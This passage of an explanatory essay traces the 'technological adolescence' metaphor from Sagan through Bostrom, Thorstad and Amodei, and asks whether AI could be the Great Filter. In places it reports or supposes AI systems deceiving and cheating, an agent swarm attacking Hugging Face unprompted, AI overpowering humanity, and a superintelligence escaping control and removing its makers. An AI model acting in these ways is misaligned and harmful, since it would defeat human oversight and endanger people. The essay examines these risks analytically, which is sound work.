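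MacAskill's second metaphor, quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022), suggests another way for the critical period to end. It compares history to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. The glass might turn out beautiful or deformed, or it might shatter. Society could likewise become stable simply because it had become hard to change, whether it was good or bad. If it was bad, Bostrom would call the outcome a flawed realization of humanity's potential, though it might still have a high L in the Drake equation.

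MacAskill did not keep to one age for humanity. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, whose opening appears in RealClearHistory's *Is Humanity Just Beginning?* (2022), he called humanity "barely an infant struggling to walk". In Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future* he made it five months old. He was counting people there instead of years, and far more people are alive in a modern century than in an ancient one. He also put the age of our species at 300,000 years, which by Ord's method would make humanity 24. The table converts these and some other assumptions to an 80-year life:

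| What counts as humanity's whole life | Humanity's age now |
|---|---|
| 1 million years, with 200,000 behind us (Ord) | 16 years |
| 1 million years, with 300,000 behind us | 24 years |
| 2 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, with 200,000 behind us | 8 years |
| all the people who will ever live, if 1,000 are still to come for each person alive now | 10 months |
| the billion years for which Earth stays habitable | 6 days |
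| extinction 100 years from now | two weeks short of 80 |

The last row shows why calling humanity young is a prediction. We can measure how long our species has existed, but whether that makes it young depends on how long it will last. A writer who fears that humanity may soon destroy itself therefore cannot use its youth as evidence that it won't. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, acknowledged the uncertainty when he called humanity "barely adolescent (one hopes)".

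A reviewer in The Philosopher criticized MacAskill for asking readers to imagine living through every human life in turn, as if all of humanity were one person. The reviewer calls this an allegory, not an argument, and says that it shades into the metaphor of the teenager. Both turn an obligation to future people into a matter of self-interest, which makes the metaphor misleading about how wisdom might catch up. Reckless teenagers who survive usually suffer some of the consequences themselves and learn from them. A generation that takes risks with the future may be dead before the harm occurs, and the people harmed will have had no say in the decision.

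### Thorstad's objection

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) asked whether anyone had given good reasons to believe that the danger will end. Many writers who consider existential risk very high conclude that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. But if the risk stays high, he argued, a civilization that survives this century will probably perish in a later one, so saving it now gains less than they suppose. These pessimists can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the risk will soon fall steeply and stay low.

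Risk must fall early and to a low level. An online *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the version of the paper that Thorstad published in 2023, puts the dangerous period at less than 50 centuries and the risk afterwards at less than 1 percent per century. This claim demands more than Sagan's remark that some civilizations get through safely. It requires that risk was moderate for most of history, rose recently, and will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there.

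Thorstad considered three reasons to expect such a fall, and none convinced him. The first is that humanity is growing wiser, an argument the *Summary* traces to Sagan, Bostrom and Ord. (In 2014 Bostrom compared humans facing advanced AI to children playing with a bomb.) The *Summary* notes that nobody has made the argument precisely.

A precise version would have to explain what wiser people would do and how much each step would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 10 percent per century and has to fall to 0.1 percent. If greater wisdom halved the risk, it would still be 50 times too high. Reaching 0.1 percent would take between six and seven halvings, and later generations would have to remain as wise in every country able to build the relevant weapons. History gives little reason to count on that. Germany, for example, had some of the best universities in the world in 1930 and was at war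 with much of the world ten years later.

The second reason is Aschenbrenner's model. In the discussion of an online version of Thorstad's paper, also titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant had the impression, which they had not checked, that the result depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially and quickly. If that is right, the steep fall in risk comes largely from Aschenbrenner's assumption about safety research, and economists have no record of past existential risks to test it against. The third reason is Sagan's hope of settling other planets. Settling them would not help against a war or a hostile technology that reached every settlement.

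### What can be said in reply

Perhaps the best reply to Thorstad is that some dangers occur only once. In his interview with Ord, Fitch distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity remains in a certain condition, such as having no defence against asteroids. A transition risk comes from making a particular change, such as introducing a powerful new technology. If most of the danger comes from transitions, and only a limited number of dangerous inventions are possible, the risk will fall once they have all been made. If five such inventions remain and each has a 10 percent chance of destroying the civilization that makes it, the chance of surviving all five is about 59 percent. A civilization that survives them faces no further risk from new inventions.

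Bostrom's technological maturity would then mark the end of the danger, even for a civilization that had grown no wiser. This answers Sagan's worry that new inventions might keep bringing new dangers, but only if an invention stops being dangerous once people have survived its arrival. People survived the introduction of nuclear weapons in 1945, and the weapons still threaten them 81 years later. Each transition may leave behind a state risk, which Bostrom's category of later ruin allows for.

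Another reply is that people have sometimes reduced a danger sharply and permanently. Smallpox killed people for many centuries, but it has killed nobody since the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Such success can sustain itself, because a disease with no remaining cases cannot spread. A system of treaties and inspections might make a weapon similarly hard to bring back. However, doctors learned to defeat smallpox through long experience of it, and Ord himself points out that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error".

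Near misses can partly make up for the missing experience. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They had learned something without fighting a nuclear war, but both then built more weapons. The episode is therefore evidence that wisdom can grow after a fright, though not that it grows enough to bring the risk close to zero.

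Defenders of the time of perils can also argue that they need not be confident the risk will fall, because even a modest chance of a very long and safe future might justify a great deal of effort. A critic can fairly answer that a modest chance needs support too, especially for a claim with so many parts. This defence also loses the reassurance that the comparison with growing up seemed to offer. It is closer to Parfit's version, in which humanity survives if it acts wisely, with no guarantee that it will.

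Thorstad's objection leaves much of the ordinary case for caution intact. He challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which depends on the enormous number of people who might live later. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes his conclusion as a case for optimism, since protecting the future is worth more if it is likely to last. But the people alive today would also die in a catastrophe, so they have reason to prevent one even if the danger never ends.

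## Technological adolescence in writing about AI, 2014 to 2026

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humans facing the prospect of a vastly more intelligent machine to small children playing with a bomb, because he thought their conduct was far too immature for the power they held. A sensible child would put the bomb down, leave the room and find an adult. But Bostrom saw no adult to find, and he imagined many children, each with a separate trigger. He thought one of them was bound to press it just to see what would happen.

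This danger is greater than that from one reckless teenager because many groups could each cause a disaster. If ten laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of building something disastrous, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If five of the ten became perfectly careful, the chance would still be about 23 percent. Humanity could therefore become much wiser on average and still be in danger from its least careful members.

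Bostrom thought humanity was not ready for superintelligence and would not be ready for a long time. He compared humanity to a child holding a bomb, who has no time to grow up. He recommended becoming as competent as possible beforehand, as if preparing for a difficult exam, but he did not promise that this would be enough.

In a 2025 TED talk, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, drew a more hopeful lesson from the absence of adults. He told his audience that nobody was secretly working to make sure AI turned out well, so they would have to be the adults. He called AI an invitation to step into "technological maturity". Harris meant something close to Sagan's wisdom and restraint, whereas Bostrom uses the phrase for near-complete technological capability.

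### Amodei's rite of passage

Dario Amodei runs an AI laboratory, which in Bostrom's comparison would be one of the children with a trigger. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with the astronomer's question from *Contact*, about how the aliens survived their technological adolescence, and Amodei wishes he had their answer. He writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and will soon receive almost unimaginable power. He doubts that its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it.

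Like Amodei, Sagan worried about power without wisdom, but he expected the critical moment to last a few centuries. Amodei thinks AI better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, and will very probably arrive within a few. If a civilization has an even chance of surviving its dangerous period, the risk averages about 0.2 percent a year over 300 years, but about 13 percent a year over five. Sagan could hope that people's loyalties would widen over several generations, but Amodei can't wait for that, so he relies mainly on company safeguards, laws and export controls.

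His picture of adulthood comes from an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He now describes it as the dream of a civilization that has dealt with the risks and uses powerful AI with skill and compassion. Such a civilization has made enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace, and its people still find meaning in their lives. This adulthood combines Sagan's maturity with much of Bostrom's technological maturity. A civilization could have one without the other, since it might use AI to cure its diseases without becoming any more compassionate.

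Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines the same story happening on thousands of worlds. A species learns to use tools, survives industrialization and nuclear weapons, and then learns "to shape sand into machines that think". He credits the idea to Sagan's *Contact*, though his version is closer to the passage on the time of perils in *Pale Blue Dot*.

Amodei calls AI the "hardest and final challenge". Sagan expected new inventions to keep bringing new dangers and named none as the last. If Amodei is right, he can answer Thorstad, who asks why the risk should fall, because a civilization with trustworthy AI could use it to foresee and prevent later dangers. Amodei hopes for this but says it is not guaranteed. His own discussion of biology gives a reason for doubt. A pathogen spreads by itself, while a defence requires people to detect it and then organize vaccination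 and treatment for whole populations, so a defender with the same AI as the attacker could still respond too late.

He believes that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, and he closes by observing that it tends to find the necessary strength and wisdom "seemingly at the last minute". *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a long review of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, compares this record to that of Inspector Clouseau or Buffy the Vampire Slayer. An unbroken record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because a species that had failed even once would not be around to count its successes. Near misses such as the B-59 incident are more informative and less encouraging.

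### Five risks

Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. Each is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinks ten times as fast as we do. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. The table lists his five answers and shows how each might affect L, a question he does not raise.

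| Risk | What Amodei fears | Possible effect on L |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems pursue their own aims and overpower humanity | depends on whether the machines remain detectable |
| Misuse for destruction | individuals or small groups use AI to kill on a huge scale | shorter, if technical society ends |
| Misuse for seizing power | a state or company uses AI to impose a lasting tyranny | could be longer |
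| Economic disruption | mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth | small, unless society collapses |
| Indirect effects | very rapid change brings dangers that nobody foresaw | unknown |

Amodei's argument does not depend on L. He does not claim that the galaxy's silence shows that civilizations fail, and his thousands of worlds are imaginary. If astronomers found many old civilizations in the galaxy, he would have at least part of the answer he wished for, but he would have the same reasons to worry about bioweapons and dictators. Sagan, by contrast, saw the search for other civilizations as a way to learn whether survival was possible.

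The second risk changes who would have to mature. In Sagan's scenario of someone steering an asteroid toward the Earth, that person had to be a ruler with nuclear weapons and a staff of experts. Amodei worries that AI could give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. He argues that the people now able to release a plague are mostly disciplined professionals with a great deal to lose, so few people have both the ability and the motive. If AI gave ten million people the ability, and each had one chance in a billion of using it successfully in a given year, the risk of a successful attack would be about 1 percent a year, even though almost everyone in the group was harmless.

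No realistic improvement in humanity's average wisdom would remove that danger. Amodei therefore wants companies to block dangerous requests, governments to require screening of orders for synthetic genes, and researchers to develop better vaccines and air purification. These measures limit what reckless people can do, and they would help even if humanity became no wiser. He admits that attackers may lack the patience for a project that takes months, but considers this "very flimsy protection".

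### Who is the adolescent?

Amodei's title presents technology as the adolescent, but his opening is about humanity. When he asks whether our systems are mature enough, he seems to mean institutions. Later he compares Claude's constitution, the document of values and principles that Anthropic uses to train the AI model, to a letter from a dead parent sealed until adulthood, with the AI as the child and the company as the parent.

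His readers also differ over whether the adolescent is humanity or AI. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* compares humanity to a teenager with the keys to a supercar. *Part I* of a Techstrong series on power and wisdom describes AI as growing up faster than the institutions around it, and attributes adolescent volatility and poor judgment to the tools. Tax Research UK, a blog on tax and political economy, calls the metaphor "well chosen" because strength arrives before judgment, but it too describes AI as entering adolescence.

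Who counts as the adolescent affects what growing up would require. If it is AI, its makers need to train it better, as a parent would. If it is humanity or its institutions, the makers are part of the problem and need restraint as well. Amodei recommends both. He wants companies to shape their models' character and study the models' inner workings, and he also lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power. Sagan used the term less ambiguously, since for him the adolescent was always a civilization, and its technology made its adolescence dangerous.

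Amodei also opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing governments to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who is wise but takes a day to say hello. Two hobbits struggle to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. In this comparison, governments are wise enough but too slow, which is nearly the reverse of adolescence. A slow government mainly needs to decide sooner, while an immature one needs better judgment and could do harm if rushed.

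Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, uses the metaphor differently in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He argues that "adult" governance means leaving most AI, which he calls "Boring AI", free of new restrictions and intervening only against proven risks from the most advanced systems. He wants laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and he wants proper data on whether they work. This approach is sensible for harms that are small and frequent enough to measure, but it is poor guidance for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because nobody could prove the risk by experience and then correct the law.

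### A natural stage or a company's choice

A critic might say that the metaphor of technological adolescence makes business decisions look inevitable. Adolescence happens to everyone who lives long enough, but companies decide when to build and release AI models.

The clearest statement of this objection comes from a discourse analysis generated by a language model, also titled *The Adolescence Of Technology* and dated two days after the essay appeared. It contrasts the inevitability of a child's adolescence with a chief executive's choice to deploy an unsafe system. It also picks out Amodei's phrase "Humanity is about to be handed" great power, which leaves out the companies doing the handing, including Anthropic. The analysis adds that because people expect turbulence from teenagers, the metaphor may encourage patience with problems that would call for a recall in a defective product.

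AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes the industry more broadly, arguing that the prevailing "common sense" about AI makes the technology's current path appear inevitable. In Fortune, Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) described Amodei's essay as partly a "novella-length marketing message", since Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company. Kahn did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. Quartz similarly called the essay a "positioning statement".

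Amodei's case for inevitability does not depend on the metaphor, and this is the best answer to the charge. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and its value enormous, and that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian states would continue. He also calls for laws that would bind his own company, which suggests he does not want the public to wait patiently for AI to mature. He says the outcome depends on our character and determination, so he treats only the test as inevitable.

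This answer is only partly convincing. Companies choose to compete, and each one that keeps building gives the others a reason to do the same. *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that Amodei ends by affirming his commitment to the race and offering only "a slight moderation". The review also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who complained that Amodei dismissed people more worried than he is with labels such as "quasi-religious" without engaging with their arguments. It finds it ironic that Amodei faults others for sounding like science fiction in an essay that opens with *Contact*.

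Another criticism is that the word "adolescence" suggests a happy ending. The metaphor assumes a lasting subject that is heading toward maturity, according to a summary of a blog essay also titled *The Adolescence Of Technology*, but in many past cases technical power outran institutions and led to centralization, fragmentation or collapse. This resembles Mix's objection to Sagan. The summary also includes a fair doubt about whether such a history might over-represent failures because people notice them more. Its practical proposal is that if nobody can build AI above some level of capability while keeping it clear who is responsible for its actions, that should limit what companies deploy. This proposal does not depend on the historical claim.

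### Slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, was fundamentally untenable. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he calls on the industry to slow down. He argues in terms of speed and cites the January essay for its account of the risks, but does not open with that essay's comparison with adolescence.

He gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He also argued that extra time had become more useful. Studying the models of 2023 to learn to control powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human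 psychology, but current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviours directly.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell emphasize that a civilization that moves slowly spends longer exposed to the dangers it already faces. Suppose that building powerful AI now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that two more years of safety research would cut this to 10 percent. Suppose also that each year of waiting carries a 1 percent risk from existing technology. The chance of surviving is 80 percent without the delay and 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 88 percent, with it. Waiting would lower the chance of survival only if the risk from existing technology exceeded about 6 percent a year. If the two years produced no useful research, however, the delay would lower the chance of survival even at 1 percent a year. Amodei is therefore right to insist that developers must use the time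 well.

In Sagan's account, the civilizations that survive set limits on what they would do. Amodei proposes three steps toward something similar. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic and authoritarian states would try to coordinate. Only the last step would extend the limits to a whole civilization, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States.

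Heads of rival companies supported the plan, but governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Sagan's best example of a successful limit, the ban on CFCs, did not face this kind of opposition. His proposal to postpone asteroid deflection was easier still, because nobody expected deflection to earn them trillions of dollars.

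In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. These limits are the proposal closest to Sagan's idea, because they specify something developers may not do. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

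In the November essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what builders and governments choose. This is compatible with Sagan's averages, because the share of civilizations that survive can result from their choices, just as a country's rate of road deaths results partly from how people drive. The average does not determine what happens to any one civilization. Amodei now describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which keeps Sagan's idea of a limited period of danger but drops the comparison with growing up.

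Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. They disagree partly about whether careful work on weaker systems will carry over to much stronger ones, which nobody has yet been able to check.

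### AI as the Great Filter

In a 2024 paper, Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, connected AI with L. He asked whether AI could be Hanson's Great Filter and proposed that technical civilizations typically last only about 100 to 200 years. In 1965 Shklovskii had listed a crisis brought on by artificial intelligent beings as one of several dangers, but Garrett suggested that AI alone might explain why we have detected no other civilizations.

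He argues that a civilization invents radio and computers at about the same stage, and that its AI then improves much faster than its ability to live on other planets. Software can improve as fast as computation allows, while settlers must deal with distance, radiation and the cost of launching everything they need. The civilization therefore develops superintelligence while all its people still live on one world. Before superintelligence arrives, rival states may give AI systems control of their weapons and fight a war too fast for anyone to stop. Afterwards, a superintelligence may have little reason to keep its makers alive.

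For the Earth, Garrett counted 80 years, from about 1960, when astronomers could first exchange signals between the stars, to a possible superintelligence forecast for around 2040. He then assumed that other civilizations follow much the same schedule. With Sagan's rate of one new civilization per decade, an L of 100 to 200 years gives an N of 10 to 20. With the Green Bank rate of one per year, N is 100 to 200. The searches so far could easily have missed either number of civilizations, but they could also easily have missed the much larger numbers that several other explanations imply.

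Because L is an average, Garrett's estimate implies that almost no civilizations survive for long. If failed civilizations last 100 years and successful ones last a billion, L stays below 200 years only if fewer than one civilization in ten million succeeds. Garrett urges governments to regulate AI and to establish settlements beyond the Earth, but his estimate requires that almost no civilization in the galaxy manages to do this. If those measures saved one civilization in a million, L would be about 1,100 years, and if they saved one in a thousand, it would be about a million years.

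Amodei's optimism is incompatible with the belief that AI explains the silence. If the odds of surviving AI are good on most worlds, AI removes fewer than half of the civilizations that reach it, and Sagan's estimate of a million civilizations would fall to no less than 500,000. AI could therefore have little effect on N even if it is the greatest danger humanity has faced.

### If the machines survive

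Even if AI destroys nearly every species that builds it, the AI itself may be visible from other stars. Katja Grace, who later founded the research group AI Impacts, pointed out in 2010 that an AI that escaped human control might reshape the reachable universe for its own purposes. Such a planet would have passed the Great Filter as Hanson defines it, because its technology would have spread visibly among the stars. The extinction of the original species would therefore not make the sky look emptier to astronomers elsewhere.

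The same problem affects L, because a civilization that used radio for 100 years and was then replaced by machines that used it for another million would count as detectable for 1,000,100 years. Kipping and colleagues used the word "intelligences" for this reason. At Sagan's birth rate, if AI replaced every species that built it and one such AI in ten thousand lasted a billion years, the galaxy would contain about 10,000 of these long-lived AIs. Replacement by AI therefore cannot keep L below 200 years unless the machines also die out or stop transmitting.

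Garrett answers that in a war between states that depend on AI, the weapons would destroy the whole civilization, including the machines that control them. That is possible, since an AI needs power stations and chip factories and could lose them in a war. This explanation works less well for a superintelligence that deliberately removes its makers, because it would presumably first make sure it could run without them. Such a system would also have to be vulnerable on practically every planet, for the same reason that Garrett can allow so few survivors of any kind.

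Perhaps the machines survive but we can't detect them, because they can achieve their goals at home or use energy very efficiently. However, people who survived alongside their AI might become just as hard to detect. If advanced technology usually becomes undetectable, we should expect silence whether or not its makers are still alive, so the silence is no longer evidence that AI kills them.

Another possibility is that surviving AIs expand at close to the speed of light. The first light from their expansion would then reach us only shortly before they did, and until then we might see an empty sky. Robin Hanson and three co-authors made a similar argument about fast-expanding civilizations in general in 2021. The argument requires such civilizations to be very rare, because otherwise one would probably have reached the Earth long before humans evolved. Their rarity would then be the main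 reason we see none.

The objection shows that the silence is poor evidence that AI endangers humans, but it doesn't make AI any less dangerous. An AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with machines would be the worst outcome for us, even though it would give the Earth an enormous L. The case for the danger has to come from studying AI systems and the people who build them, as it does for Bostrom and Amodei.
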